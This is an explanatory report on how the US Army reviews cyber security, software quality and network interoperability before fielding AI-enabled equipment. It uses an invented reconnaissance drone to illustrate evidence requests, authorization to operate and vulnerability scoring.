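# Reviewing cyber security, software quality and network interfaces before AI-enabled military equipment is fielded

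## What the suitability review asks about software, cyber security and networks

Materiel release is the procedure by which the United States Army decides whether equipment is ready to go to soldiers. "Materiel" is the military word for arms, ammunition and other equipment. The procedure covers rifles, mortar rounds and the software that runs a remotely operated gun. Equipment that contains artificial intelligence, such as a sight that picks out vehicles in a camera image, must also pass it. Werner (2023), in *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI*, describes materiel release as the critical path for getting such equipment into use.

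Army Regulation 700-142, the U.S. Army's *Type Classification, Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (2013), requires three findings for a release. Equipment is safe if it does not endanger soldiers who operate it within its stated parameters. It is suitable if the Army has fully tested it and it meets its operational performance requirements. It is supportable if the Army can keep it supplied and maintained in the environment where it will operate. These findings hold only within stated limits, and use outside them is grounds for a new evaluation, as Werner notes. This matters for a detector trained on images of one region and then used in another.

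*Behind the scenes, critical process ensures weapons systems ready for Soldiers' use* (Lopez, 2024) describes the work at the Armaments Center, the Army's weapons engineering organisation at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. The center had just handled two new infantry weapons, their computerised sight and three types of ammunition. A project officer from the program leads a team that may include a safety engineer, a quality engineer, a bomb disposal specialist and people from outside organisations. The team collects assessments from the Army Test and Evaluation Command, among others. Specialists with no part in the program sit on review boards for fields such as fuzing or software, and vote on whether to concur. The office that certifies each area, called the functional authority, declares that the program has met the requirements. The Armaments Center then sends a recommendation to the official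 who decides. Until July 2026, that official was normally the general in charge of the command that would maintain the equipment.

Some urgent releases take less than 180 days and others take years, partly because one fault can affect all three findings. Thor Gustafson, who coordinates releases at the center, gave Lopez the example of an item that falls short of something the user wanted, which makes it less suitable. The shortfall may also create a hazard, so the safety engineer has to look at it. The hazard may then require a change to the technical manual, which falls under supportability.

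### The suitability questions and their documents

The center's engineers have shown the same list of questions to several audiences. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg, 2022), presented at a Nuclear Regulatory Commission conference, includes the list, and so does *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Schumeg and Werner, 2023), from nineteen months later.

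Under suitability, reviewers ask whether the system meets its requirements, how it will function in an operational setting and whether it is reliable enough for its missions. They ask whether the Army Test and Evaluation Command has evaluated it and agrees. They also ask whether the program recorded the faults found in testing, whether the fixes work, and about configuration audits, which compare the system as built with its design and its specification. The remaining questions are whether the program has found and mitigated the cyber vulnerabilities, whether anyone has assessed the software, whether units can use the system on the network and whether it interfaces with what is already there.

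Six documents go with these questions. Three are the test command's evaluation, a quality and reliability statement, and an assessment of how well the system fits the people who will use it. The table lists the other three, with their predecessors in Table 4-2 of Regulation 700-142. The slides list the questions and documents separately, so the pairing is an inference, though probably correct.

| Question | Document in the 2022–2023 lists | Document in the 2013 regulation | Functional authority in 2013 |
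|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber vulnerabilities | Risk Management Framework | Certification statement under DIACAP, an earlier security procedure | Chief Information Officer/G-6, the Army's head office for information technology |
| Software | Software quality statement | Software suitability statement | Lead engineering office of the command that maintains the equipment |
| Network and interface | Army Interoperability Certification | Army Interoperability Certification statement; Certificate of Networthiness | Chief Information Officer/G-6 |

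The Risk Management Framework is the procedure the US Department of Defense (the Department, styled the Department of War since September 2025) uses to choose, check and monitor security controls, which are required safeguards such as access control and logging. It leads to an authorization to operate, an official's written acceptance of the remaining cyber risk. The software quality statement is a signed finding that the software has been assessed and is fit for release. Army Interoperability Certification is the finding that a system exchanges data correctly with the other systems on the Army network. An outside agency used to run the interoperability tests for the center's mortar software, but Arnold, Hardin and colleagues (2026) report in *Armaments Center's zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches* that the mortar team now builds them into its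 own development. This saves time and money, but it also moves testing closer to the people who develop the software, and Gustafson values the review boards because their members come from outside the program.

Table 4-2 lists nine documents and is more specific about who signs them than about what the signer must find. For the security and network documents, the only requirement is that the program has obtained them. For the software suitability statement, the whole requirement is "Software is suitable." The meaning of "suitable" has to come from other regulations and the judgement of the engineers who sign.

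The division of labour in the table can make it unclear which office is responsible for an AI failure. For example, if someone paints a pattern on a truck and the sight no longer marks it as a vehicle, that could count as a cyber attack or as a software defect. Under the 2013 arrangement, different offices signed for each.

The rules have since changed. The Army reissued Regulation 700-142 in February 2020, according to the document history in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for *Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (1995), and by March 2022 Schumeg cited a successor, Regulation 770-3, above the list of questions. The Army also deleted DIACAP and the Certificate of Networthiness from its information technology regulation, which now refers readers to a separate regulation on cyber security. A "Networthiness Certification" still appears on a later slide of Werner's 2023 presentation, though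 not in the main list. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) reports that a new policy replaced the process in Regulation 770-3 in July 2026. The policy keeps the three findings but gives the release decision to Portfolio Acquisition Executives, the officials responsible for groups of Army programs.

### Names that are easy to confuse

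The software quality statement in the recent lists serves the same purpose as the software suitability statement in the 2013 regulation. The software supportability statement is a separate document, which belongs to the supportability part of the review and covers how the Army will maintain the software after release. The 2013 regulation also has a software safety statement.

People inside the system also confuse the suitability statement with the supportability statement. Hilburn (2021) titled a slide deck *Army Software Suitability Statement Criteria for AI*, but its second slide says that the evidence goes into the "Software Supportability Statement". Both names shorten to SSS, and under the 2013 rules the same software engineering center normally wrote both statements. The slides cover defects, tests and versions, so they are clearly about fitness for release.

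"Suitability" means different things in different offices. In materiel release the term is broad, and Table 4-2 includes effectiveness, survivability, reliability and interoperability under "suitable". Operational testers use the word more narrowly. In its guidance on testing software programs, the U.S. Department of Defense treats effectiveness, suitability and survivability as separate evaluations. The Department's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in its 2021 annual report that software quality and cyber security often determine effectiveness and survivability. A test report may therefore rate a system "suitable" but cover its cyber security in another chapter, which a release reviewer who reads only that rating would miss.

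### What a learned component is

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. A learned component gets its rules from training.

Take the sight that marks vehicles. Engineers gather images, and people label them: vehicle here, nothing there. The engineers choose a neural network, which is a long formula that turns the pixel values of an image into a score for "vehicle". The formula contains a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. Write $f(x; w)$ for the score that the network gives to image $x$ when its weights are $w$, and $y$ for the correct label. Training looks for weights that make the average error small over all $n$ labelled images:

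$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{error}\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

The training algorithm starts from more or less arbitrary weights, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this very many times. The engineers then test the network on images kept out of the training set. They may also prune it, removing parts that seem to contribute little, so that it runs on a small computer. Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, identifies pruning as one of the places where a safety reviewer needs to set limits.

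The finished product is a neural network, stored as a file of numbers, with ordinary code around it. That code resizes the image, feeds it to the network, compares the score with a threshold that somebody picked, and draws a box on the display. It can have all the usual vulnerabilities and bugs, so the old checks are still needed. The network is harder to check because training data, in Schumeg's words, "determines how the system operates under expected conditions". Nobody wrote a rule for unexpected conditions, and the network will still produce a score in them.

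### Three assumptions under strain

Hilburn, a quality engineer at the Armaments Center, made an early attempt to extend the software statement to trained models. The evidence for conventional software comes from examining the documents before running anything, analysing the risks, running tests with predefined outputs, tracking defects and controlling versions. Hilburn looked for an equivalent of each step for a trained model. The results were proposals in a briefing, not Army rules, and the future work they listed included a data certification process, which did not yet exist. They still help show where the conventional checks depend on something a trained model lacks.

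The checks depend on a reviewer being able to tell how a program will behave from its design and code. Hilburn traces two thirds of defects to requirements and design, which is why quality engineers review specifications and test procedures early. They can tell much less about a learned component this way. A network that finds tanks and one that finds cows can run identical code and differ only in their weights, and nobody can predict from reading several million weights how the sight will respond to a truck under a camouflage net.

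Hilburn's substitute is to inspect the training data. Are they unbiased? Are the categories clear? Do the images come from the environment where soldiers will use the sight, and do they cover the range of inputs it will meet? This is worth doing, but a data set is only indirect evidence of behaviour. Two networks that learned from the same images, starting from different weights, can disagree about an image that neither has seen. (Large conventional programs are hard to read as well, so part of this is a difference of degree. With conventional code, though, a patient reviewer can follow one input through to its output and say which rule applied.)

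It is also normal to assume that engineers can locate a defect and fix it. Hilburn requires both kinds of software to have no defects in the two most serious grades, given a suitable testing strategy. For training, the slides define a failure as an incorrect response. Suppose the sight misses the vehicle in three of every hundred test images that contain one. Each miss is a failure, but no faulty line of code caused it. The engineers can add more images of the kind it missed and train again, but that changes weights throughout the network, and the sight may then miss vehicles it used to find. Hilburn's process ends with regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a fix, but this catches only the losses that the tests cover. The component will never pass unless someone decides what rate of error is acceptable, and for which kinds of error, and a count of open defects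 is not enough to decide this.

Finally, the checks depend on a version staying as it was on the day of the test. For conventional software, engineers monitor the build to make sure that they release the version they tested. A component that keeps learning in the field no longer matches the tested version once it learns something new. Hilburn's remedy is to lock the system against further learning before the test, in front of a witness. This keeps the weights fixed, but the surroundings can still change, and Schumeg and Werner count changing operational environments among the safety challenges of AI. If snow falls, the enemy brings a new vehicle, or a depot fits a different camera, the incoming images no longer resemble the ones behind the test result, and the share of missed vehicles can rise even though the software is unchanged.

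The Army's own engineers disagree somewhat about how much it must change to cope with this. Werner argues that the existing release documents can already provide much of the case that an AI system is reliable and under control, with gaps to fill in areas such as data quality. However, the same presentation describes a roadmap of more than 100 activities for reducing the risk of releasing AI systems, which suggests the gaps are large. Mutuel, at the safety office of the Army's aviation and missile command, says current requirements for the safety part of the review are "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems". Both are reasoning from engineering experience. Neither presentation reports a trained system that was released with a serious flaw under the existing documents, or one whose release was stopped because of them.

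### The British counterpart

Britain's nearest equivalent, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, starts from the technology rather than the item of equipment. It applies to AI across British defence, including robots and purely digital systems, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*. It deals with ethics, quality, safety, security and assurance, according to the summary in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The two countries therefore seem to share a concern with security and quality, but the Army Interoperability Certification, the software quality statement and the release decision that combines them are specific to the US Army. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026)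 discusses the difficulties of putting the British approach into practice. The British approach does cover training data, which the American suitability list has no question about. Later British guidance for suppliers, as Burges Salmon summarises it, calls for a data card and a system card alongside the usual model card, because a description of the model alone shows too little of the risks and the surrounding system.

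## Choosing the evidence a system must show

Army programs used to start materiel release with much the same list of required documents. Under the policy the Army announced on 13 July 2026, the program team and the offices that will review the equipment first decide which requirements apply and what evidence will satisfy them. Reviewers check cyber security, software and network use later, and they cannot consider test results that nobody requested.

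The policy slightly predates its announcement. In an episode of the Army audio programme *Behind the Frontlines* that went online on 24 June, DeCarlo-White (2026) already described it as signed.

### From a checklist to a library

The U.S. Army's *Instructions for Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (2010) included a process checklist as an appendix. The Army's 2013 regulation listed 32 documents and activities for a full release: 16 for safety, 9 for suitability and 7 for supportability. Functional authorities could tailor this list with the program office, and business systems that the Army bought ready-made needed only 21 of the 32 items. For software releases, each functional authority had to write the program manager a memorandum about any item that did not apply.

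McCallum, who leads the Army's policy on materiel release, says programs faced a long list and spent their effort trying to get items removed. In McCallum's account, much of the paperwork repeated work that acquisition law, other regulations or the test process already required. Staff drafted and routed memoranda when they could have been looking at the data, and arguments about evidence came at the end, when changes cost the most.

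The replacement has three steps, which McCallum describes as the programs in the Army's pilot followed them.

1. The program assesses its risk tolerance. It considers how urgently soldiers need the equipment, how long it will stay in service, how many the Army will field and how complex it is. The purpose is to find the requirements and operational risks that matter most. A few dozen radios for a unit about to deploy would presumably justify a thinner file than a vehicle meant to serve the whole Army for thirty years.
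2. The team goes to the Materiel Release Requirements Library, a collection of possible requirements, and picks the ones that are relevant to its equipment. McCallum calls this tailoring in. Nothing applies until someone selects it.
3. The program and the functional offices sign a Materiel Release Agreement, which sets out the evidence they will need for a release decision and how they will work together to get it. They do this early, so that a safety or software engineer does not turn up with a new demand in the last month.

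McCallum does not list the library's contents or explain how a program should weigh the first step's four criteria against each other. Urgency and complexity will often conflict, and a lot depends on which one the program gives more weight. The Army plans to issue a playbook with detailed guidance and to revise Regulation 770-3.

### What the pilot measured

The Army tried the idea on software first. In 2023 it exempted some software programs from the existing policy and let them design their own release processes, then used what it learned to rewrite the software policy. In autumn 2025 it began a six-month pilot for hardware and for systems that combine hardware and software.

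McCallum writes that this pilot included 26 programs, with a participating group and a control group. A photo caption in the same article describes Launched Effects, a drone program, as "one of the 14 programs participating". The most natural reading is that 14 programs followed the new process and the other 12 were the control group, though McCallum never gives the number 12. ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (2026) repeats the figure of 26 without breaking it down.

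The Army compared timelines, workload and outcomes between the groups, using software from the company Govini to track them. It surveyed the participating programs about what had helped or hindered them, and compared the new process with the requirements of law and regulation. Programs reported less paperwork, faster decisions and better cooperation with the safety, test and sustainment offices. The only figure McCallum gives for these results is that Launched Effects delivered its drones more than eight months sooner. That is longer than the pilot lasted, so the comparison must be with an estimate of how long the old process would have taken.

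The Army has published no results on security or quality. McCallum does not say how many vulnerabilities or software defects either group found, or how many faults turned up after delivery. The results he reports cannot establish his claim that the pilot showed tailoring can "preserve the assurance Soldiers depend on". A program with fewer requirements will usually finish sooner, whether or not the missing ones mattered. McCallum also works for the office that led the pilot.

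Soldiers received the two Launched Effects drones in April and May 2026, and the Army had signed the policy by late June, which left little time for faults to appear. Faults that emerge in a second winter, or when an enemy changes its camouflage, would not have shown up yet. The groups are also small and probably quite mixed, so a moderate difference in fault rates would be hard to see. The Army plans to assess how well the new process is working, and that assessment could usefully count faults in all 26 programs a year or two after delivery.

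### What nobody asks for

There is a strong case for agreeing early on the evidence for a learned component, perhaps stronger than for ordinary equipment. A reviewer who asks for the training images a month before release may find that the supplier owns them, the contract does not cover access, and the people who labelled them have left. If the reviewer asks at the start, the program can include access to the images in the contract.

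The old checklist had a one-line requirement for software, which gave little protection against a bad detector. But an engineer normally had to sign something about software, and a stubborn one could refuse until the detector's test results arrived. When a team instead selects entries from a library, someone has to think of what to ask first. The library may have no entry on training data, or a team with a deadline may skip that entry because the supplier describes the product as a camera with some software.

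Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, give some reason to doubt that a typical program office would think to ask. They took two invented programs through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Department's main route for acquiring software. One program used AI to recommend targets from camera images, radar and intercepted signals. The other planned fuel-efficient flights without machine learning. It served as a control, because where the guidance was vague for both programs, AI was not the reason.

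Lugo and Davis examined five situations, such as obtaining data, designing tests and managing later changes. For each, they looked up what a program office should produce or decide according to the official documents, and rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent. The guidance was good on delivering software in modules and on general cyber security, but weak or absent on governing training data, tracing a model back to its origins, deciding when to retrain and handling a decline in performance. If the targeting program followed the documents, it would protect its training data and negotiate the rights to it, but it would not know how accurate the labels had to be or what record of the data's origin to demand. Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, but an office has to know that they exist and decide how to apply them.

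The study is limited evidence about materiel release. Lugo and Davis read documents rather than following real programs, their ratings are judgements, and they collected the documents in November 2025, before the new policy. They also studied how the Department plans to acquire software, not how it decides whether to issue it. But similar program offices will choose from the library, and people tend to ask for what is mentioned in their guidance.

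The reviewing offices may not make up for this, since Mutuel doubts whether even the safety requirements suit AI. Both sides could in good faith sign an agreement that does not cover how the detector was trained.

### The Armaments Center's roadmap

Several years before the reform, engineers at the Armaments Center were already working out what evidence to ask for. According to Werner, they arrived at their roadmap of just over 100 initiatives by applying Lean Six Sigma to the release process. Lean Six Sigma is a family of methods that manufacturers developed to find and remove the causes of defects.

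They began by holding brainstorming sessions with the people who take part in a release. They asked what these people knew about AI, expected of it and needed from it, and turned the answers into a list of needs. Next they drew a fishbone diagram, in which possible causes branch off a line that leads to a problem. They quantified the risks with a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, a standard engineering exercise that lists the ways something can fail and rates how much each one matters. This gave them 12 critical causes, which they compared with the list of needs.

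The engineers then scored how strongly each cause affected each stakeholder and added up the scores to find the cause with the greatest overall effect. They proposed remedies, took them back to the most affected stakeholders, and revised them. For each remaining initiative, they made what they called a "monopoly card", listing its timeline, the people and facilities it needed, and the work that had to come before and after it. The topics of the initiatives include data sets, contracts, resistance to attack, staff and feedback from the field.

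Werner does not name the 12 causes, so an outsider cannot check whether the list is complete. The scores came from the judgement of the people consulted, which is a sensible way to plan work when few AI systems have been through release. However, these scores do not show that the remedies work, and Werner reports endorsements from the stakeholders but no trials of the new process.

Despite the number of initiatives, little had been done by September 2023. One project, on designing AI systems for reliability, was still a concept with a plan for peer review and pilots. Another was further along, in which the Army hired two companies for six months to develop ways of judging training data and models. One company concentrated on data cards and model cards, which are structured descriptions of a data set or a model, and the other on measurements. A second phase had not yet started.

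The data measurements that Werner lists include whether values are missing, whether labels are correct, what fraction of the samples is unique and how evenly the samples cover the classes. These are useful, but a data set could do well on all of them and still consist entirely of photographs taken in summer. Uniqueness can also mislead, because video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different files but show the same truck. Werner says elsewhere that engineers should analyse the diversity and distribution of the data, which comes closer to what a reviewer needs to know.

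The work also produced a "safety score" for models that answer yes or no. It starts from the four possible outcomes: a correct detection ($TP$), a correct "nothing there" ($TN$), a false alarm ($FP$) and a miss ($FN$). Each outcome gets a weight $w$ that reflects its consequences. Werner does not print the formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

$$S = w_{TP}\,TP + w_{TN}\,TN + w_{FP}\,FP + w_{FN}\,FN$$

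Which of two equally accurate detectors is better can depend on how their errors are weighted. For example, detectors A and B might each be right on 95% of 1,000 test images, with A missing 40 vehicles and raising 10 false alarms, and B missing 10 and raising 40. If a correct answer scores 0, a false alarm −1 and a miss −5, A scores −210 and B scores −90. If artillery will fire at whatever the detector reports, and the weights for false alarms and misses are therefore swapped, A scores −90 and B scores −210. Someone has to choose the weights, and a Materiel Release Agreement is a good place to record them, because at that point nobody knows which choice will make the product pass.

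McCallum does not mention the roadmap, and nothing in his account indicates whether any of its measures reached the Requirements Library.

### An invented drone and its evidence request

An example makes the choice more concrete. The following drone is invented, along with all its numbers.

A brigade wants 300 small reconnaissance drones within nine months and expects to use them for four years. Each drone flies ahead of the troops with a camera. A neural network on its onboard computer finds vehicles in the pictures, and ordinary code works out where each vehicle is on the map. A radio sends the type of vehicle, its position and the time to a command post, where existing software puts a symbol on a screen. The supplier took a network that another company had trained on everyday photographs, trained it further on aerial images of vehicles, and pruned it to fit the small computer.

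Only the detection network is learned. The image preparation code, position calculation, radio software, operator's controls and update mechanism are all conventional.

The team could easily underestimate the risk. All 300 drones carry the same weights, so an enemy who finds a paint pattern that hides a truck from one drone has probably hidden it from all of them. The team might overlook this because the urgency is a reason to accept some shortfalls, and neither 300 drones nor four years is a lot by Army standards. If the team judges complexity by lines of code, the detector will also look simple, because it is a short program and a large file of numbers, and it would get the least scrutiny even though it needs the most.

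The team could take test methods from the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Lanus (2025), in *Tailorable Risk Informed AI Test Evaluation Strategy*, considers the risk, the quality of the data, and the nature and use of the model when deciding how much testing is enough. Lanus also keeps the traditional practice of breaking a system into parts to test it, which suits the drone because most of its parts need only conventional evidence. A first draft of the request might look like this.

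| Part | Kind | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Detection network | Learned | Rates of misses and false alarms by season, altitude and vehicle type, with limits agreed beforehand; results of deliberate attempts to fool it; a digital fingerprint of the weights file under test |
| Training and test images | Data behind the learned part | Records of origin and labelling; error rate in a sample of labels; number of images for each type of vehicle and terrain; proof that the test images played no part in training |
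| Camera | Conventional, but feeds the network | Exact model and settings; detection results with a dirty lens and with any approved replacement camera |
| Image preparation and detection threshold | Conventional | Tests with known correct outputs; list of open defects; the reason for the chosen threshold |
| Position calculation | Conventional | Error in metres against surveyed points, at several altitudes and camera angles |
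| Radio and message software | Conventional | Vulnerability tests; exchange of messages with the command post's actual software, including late, duplicate and false reports |
| Operator controls and updates | Conventional | Tests of access control; proof that the drone rejects unauthorised code and weights; a record of the version on each drone |

The breakdown by season is needed because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the supplier tests the network on 1,000 vehicles and it misses 50, or 5%. Of the 900 vehicles in summer fields, it missed 18, or 2%. Of the 100 in snow, it missed 32. A report that gave only the 5% figure would be accurate, but it would not show that a brigade in Alaska would have a detector that misses nearly a third of the vehicles in snow.

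The tests should also run on the drone's own computer. Lugo and Davis list dependence on hardware among the properties that distinguish AI for a buyer, since speed and performance can vary with the machine. A result from the supplier's laboratory may also be for a different network from the one soldiers will use, perhaps the version before pruning.

The negotiators will drop some of these requests. Nine months is short, and the team may decide not to collect desert images for a brigade that trains in the north, which could be reasonable. But the agreement should then record that the team considered the desert test and declined it, with the reason and the name of the person who decided, much as the old memoranda recorded items that did not apply to a software release. If the Army later sends the drones to a desert, the receiving commander can see that nobody has tested the network there.

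## Checking cyber vulnerabilities through the authorization to operate

The Army relies on the Risk Management Framework for the cyber part of the drone team's list of evidence to collect. NIST, the US standards institute, maintains the framework for federal agencies. A senior official, called the authorizing official, grants the authorization to operate.

### The seven steps

In the first step, *prepare*, the program names the people responsible, lists the information the system will handle, and draws a boundary around what the assessors will examine. For the drone, the boundary would include the camera, the onboard computer, the radio, the control and update software, and the weights file, but not the command post's software.

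To *categorize* the system, the team considers three properties. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the information, integrity that nobody can improperly alter or destroy it, and availability that it is there when soldiers need it. The team rates each one by the harm its loss would do: low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, high for severe or catastrophic harm. A reasonable result for the drone would be:

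$$\{(\text{confidentiality, moderate}),\ (\text{integrity, high}),\ (\text{availability, moderate})\}$$

An enemy who intercepted the video would see what the brigade is looking at, and one who stole the weights file could practise against the detector away from the battlefield. An altered position could send artillery fire to the wrong place. Availability matters less because the brigade expects to lose some drones and has other scouts. Another team might rate integrity moderate rather than high, because a soldier looks at the picture before anyone fires. The high rating requires more controls, so a team with only nine months has a reason to prefer the moderate one.

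The team then *selects* controls. It starts with the baseline for the system's combination of ratings, adjusts it, and explains every change in a security plan. Military systems keep the three ratings separate, so a high integrity rating does not also bring in the strictest availability controls. Engineers *implement* the controls and assessors *assess* them. If a control requires that only authorised people can load new weights, an assessor might check whether the drone rejects a file without a valid signature.

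Some controls will fail. Each open weakness goes into a plan of action and milestones, which lists the person responsible for it, the planned correction and a date. For example, if the team finds that the drone keeps no log of who changed its settings, the planned correction could be a software update in March, with the brigade required to keep a paper log until then.

The authorizing official reads the plan together with the assessment and decides whether to *authorize* the system. The official can approve it, approve it with conditions or refuse. A signed authorization can therefore come with a long list of known weaknesses, which a release reviewer also needs to read. An approval has traditionally lasted up to three years, during which the program *monitors* the system, scans it again and reviews its controls.

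### The successor announced in 2025

On 24 September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC), criticising the older framework for its static checklists and manual processes. Mondaq's *Department Of Defense Launches CSRMC* adds that critics found the older framework slow and too prescriptive.

The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, an official chart, groups the seven steps into five phases. The design phase covers the prepare, categorize and select steps. The build phase covers implement, the test phase covers assess, the onboard phase covers authorize, and the operations phase covers monitor.

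The larger change comes after approval, when systems on the Department's network are to send data continuously to a monitoring service. Its staff watch dashboards and alerts, and a watch officer can disconnect a system whose risk becomes too high. The aim is to keep the authorization current through constant checking, instead of revisiting it when it is about to expire. A July 2026 memorandum set minimum requirements for the organisations that do this monitoring. They have at most 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command (Edwards, 2026, *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*).

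Mondaq describes the Construct as a replacement for the framework, but the older rules seem to remain in force. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* lists no replacement through 3 August 2026 for Instruction 8510.01, which makes the framework binding. The U.S. Army's *Enhancing Cybersecurity Strategies Reviews for Decisive Overmatch* (2025), a memorandum from three months after the announcement, still cites that instruction. A program in late 2026 will probably have to complete the framework's seven steps, and people will probably call them by the names of the Construct's phases.

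It is also doubtful that the reform will speed up approvals. *Outpaced*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues that reforms have barely changed the first half of the military's software approval process, and that this half takes the most time.

Continuous monitoring would help with the drone's conventional software, since a strange login or a burst of unexpected radio traffic can set off an alert. But a detector that starts missing trucks produces neither of these signs. The drones could report how often they detect a vehicle, and a sudden drop would be worth investigating. Flying over a valley with no vehicles would cause the same drop, though, so someone would still have to look at the pictures.

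### How known flaws get a number and a score

Engineers use two main kinds of tool to look for flaws in conventional software. A code scanner reads the program's source and flags suspicious patterns, such as an instruction that copies a radio message into memory without checking its length. A vulnerability scanner lists the software installed on a machine and compares the versions with a catalogue of known flaws.

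Each entry in that catalogue has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. CVE-2025-32434, for example, is a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. A doctored weights file could run an attacker's commands when a program loaded it, even with a setting meant to prevent this turned on. A reviewer can use the identifier to look up which versions have the flaw and which later version removes it. If the drone's supplier used an affected version, a scanner can find it in minutes and the supplier can replace it.

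There are far more entries than anyone can fix at once, so engineers rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw between 0 and 10 points for severity. Version 3.1 has a fairly simple formula for flaws whose damage stays within the vulnerable component:

$$\text{score} = 6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22\,V K P U$$

The result is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. $C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. $V$ depends on how close the attacker must get. It is 0.85 for an attack across a network, 0.62 for one from an adjacent network or within radio range, and 0.2 for one that requires touching the device. $K$ is 0.77 for an easy attack and 0.44 for a hard one. $P$ is 0.85 when the attacker needs no account, and $U$ is 0.85 when the attacker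 needs no help from a user.

Suppose the drone's radio software has a flaw that lets anyone within range take over the onboard computer without difficulty. All three kinds of damage are high, so the first term is 5.87. The second is 2.84, and the score is 8.8. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and anything above that as critical. (Version 4.0, from 2023, replaces the formula with a ranking of combinations, but the scorer still judges access, difficulty and damage.)

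A truck whose paint pattern hides it from a drone's detector is hard to score. The attacker needs no account and no help from a user, and the attack damages only integrity, if it damages anything the system lists. The difficulty is in rating how close the attacker gets to the drone, since nobody touches it or sends it any data, and the pattern reaches it only as light. A scorer who picks "network" because the attack works at a distance gets 7.5, which is high. One who picks "physical" because paint is physical gets 4.6, which is medium. Neither choice really fits, because the scoring system was designed for flaws in code that an attacker reaches through some interface.

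In practice, nobody is likely to score the weakness, because it will have no CVE entry. The CVE catalogue works because thousands of organisations run the same version of the same product, so they can all learn of a flaw from one entry. The drone's detector is a custom neural network on 300 drones, and its owner has good reason to keep its weaknesses secret. The supplier also has no faulty line of code to patch and can only retrain the network with pictures of painted trucks, which carries the usual risk of new missed detections.

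A weakness without an identifier can still go into the plan of action if testers describe it as a rate under stated conditions. If they find that the pattern cuts the detection rate from 95% to 40% at a height of 150 metres, the entry could record those figures, set a date for retraining and require soldiers to watch the raw video in the meantime. The entry also needs a closing condition so that the program can tell when it has fixed the weakness. This could be 85% detection with the pattern and a loss of no more than two percentage points without it.

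### The Department's guide for AI systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is the most detailed official attempt to adapt the procedure. It first appeared in July 2024. Version 2, released a year later, mainly added controls to consider when assessing the model itself, meaning the learned component.

The guide covers a system's design, development, deployment, use, monitoring and disposal. In the design stage, a program examines its suppliers and data sources, and writes security requirements into contracts. During development, it protects the training environment, because someone who can alter the images or their labels can plant a weakness that appears only later. Before deployment, it decides when the model will stop learning and what would make retraining necessary. At disposal, it destroys the data, weights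 and test results, because an enemy could exploit a readable weights file on a discarded drone.

The guide divides an AI system into the model and an infrastructure layer, meaning the computers, storage, network and supporting software that host the model. Only the infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate. The model goes through a shorter procedure called Assess Only, which produces evidence on its origin, training, scan results and tests that is added to the infrastructure's file. For a weapon system or an autonomous vehicle, the Department of Defense expects the full seven steps for the system and Assess Only for the model.

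Army rules leave some room for argument about which category the drone belongs in. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025) requires a tactical radio network to have its own authorization, as must an application that counts as major because of its complexity and the information in it. Off-the-shelf and open-source applications need only an assessment, and a radio that has passed certain other checks can join a network that is already authorized. A program in a hurry might present the drone as one more device on the brigade's network. That would be a poor fit, because the drone has its own computer, sensors and control software, and people may shoot at what it reports.

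Under the guide's division, a model can also inherit controls from its infrastructure. If the onboard computer encrypts its storage and restricts who may log in, those controls protect the weights file too, and the model's assessors need not repeat the work. This is sensible for threats to the file, but encryption and login restrictions do not affect the images the detector receives from the camera, such as those of the painted truck.

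The guide supports a second way to save work, which the Department calls reciprocity. One office may rely on another's authorization after checking that the evidence meets the needs of the new use. Suppose the Air Force has already assessed the drone's detector for cameras that guard airfields. The Army could reuse the scan of its software libraries with little worry. The detection results may not carry over, because a camera on a pole views vehicles from the side, at close range and on tarmac. An official under time pressure could easily accept both with one signature. Reuse is likely to grow because the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, makes software reuse a goal across the Department.

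Adding a model to an authorized system typically does not require a new authorization, but the guide gives the authorizing official the final say and calls for a new decision if the risk changes. A small update to ordinary software usually means a small change in risk. For a model, the size of the change is a poor indicator of risk, because retraining can replace all of the weights without changing the surrounding code.

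The guide is advisory, but the procedure it covers is binding. Military organisations may choose how to carry out the requirements, and each keeps its own tolerance for risk. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though organisations should use it in their annual reviews and, where feasible, for updates. Other offices set expectations for performance. The Department says authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions.

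This separation of security from performance works well enough for a server that stores personnel records, but for a detector it again leaves unclear which office is responsible for the painted truck, because a successful attack looks like poor performance. The engineers responsible for performance may have measured it only on unpainted trucks.

### Tracing one threat to its controls

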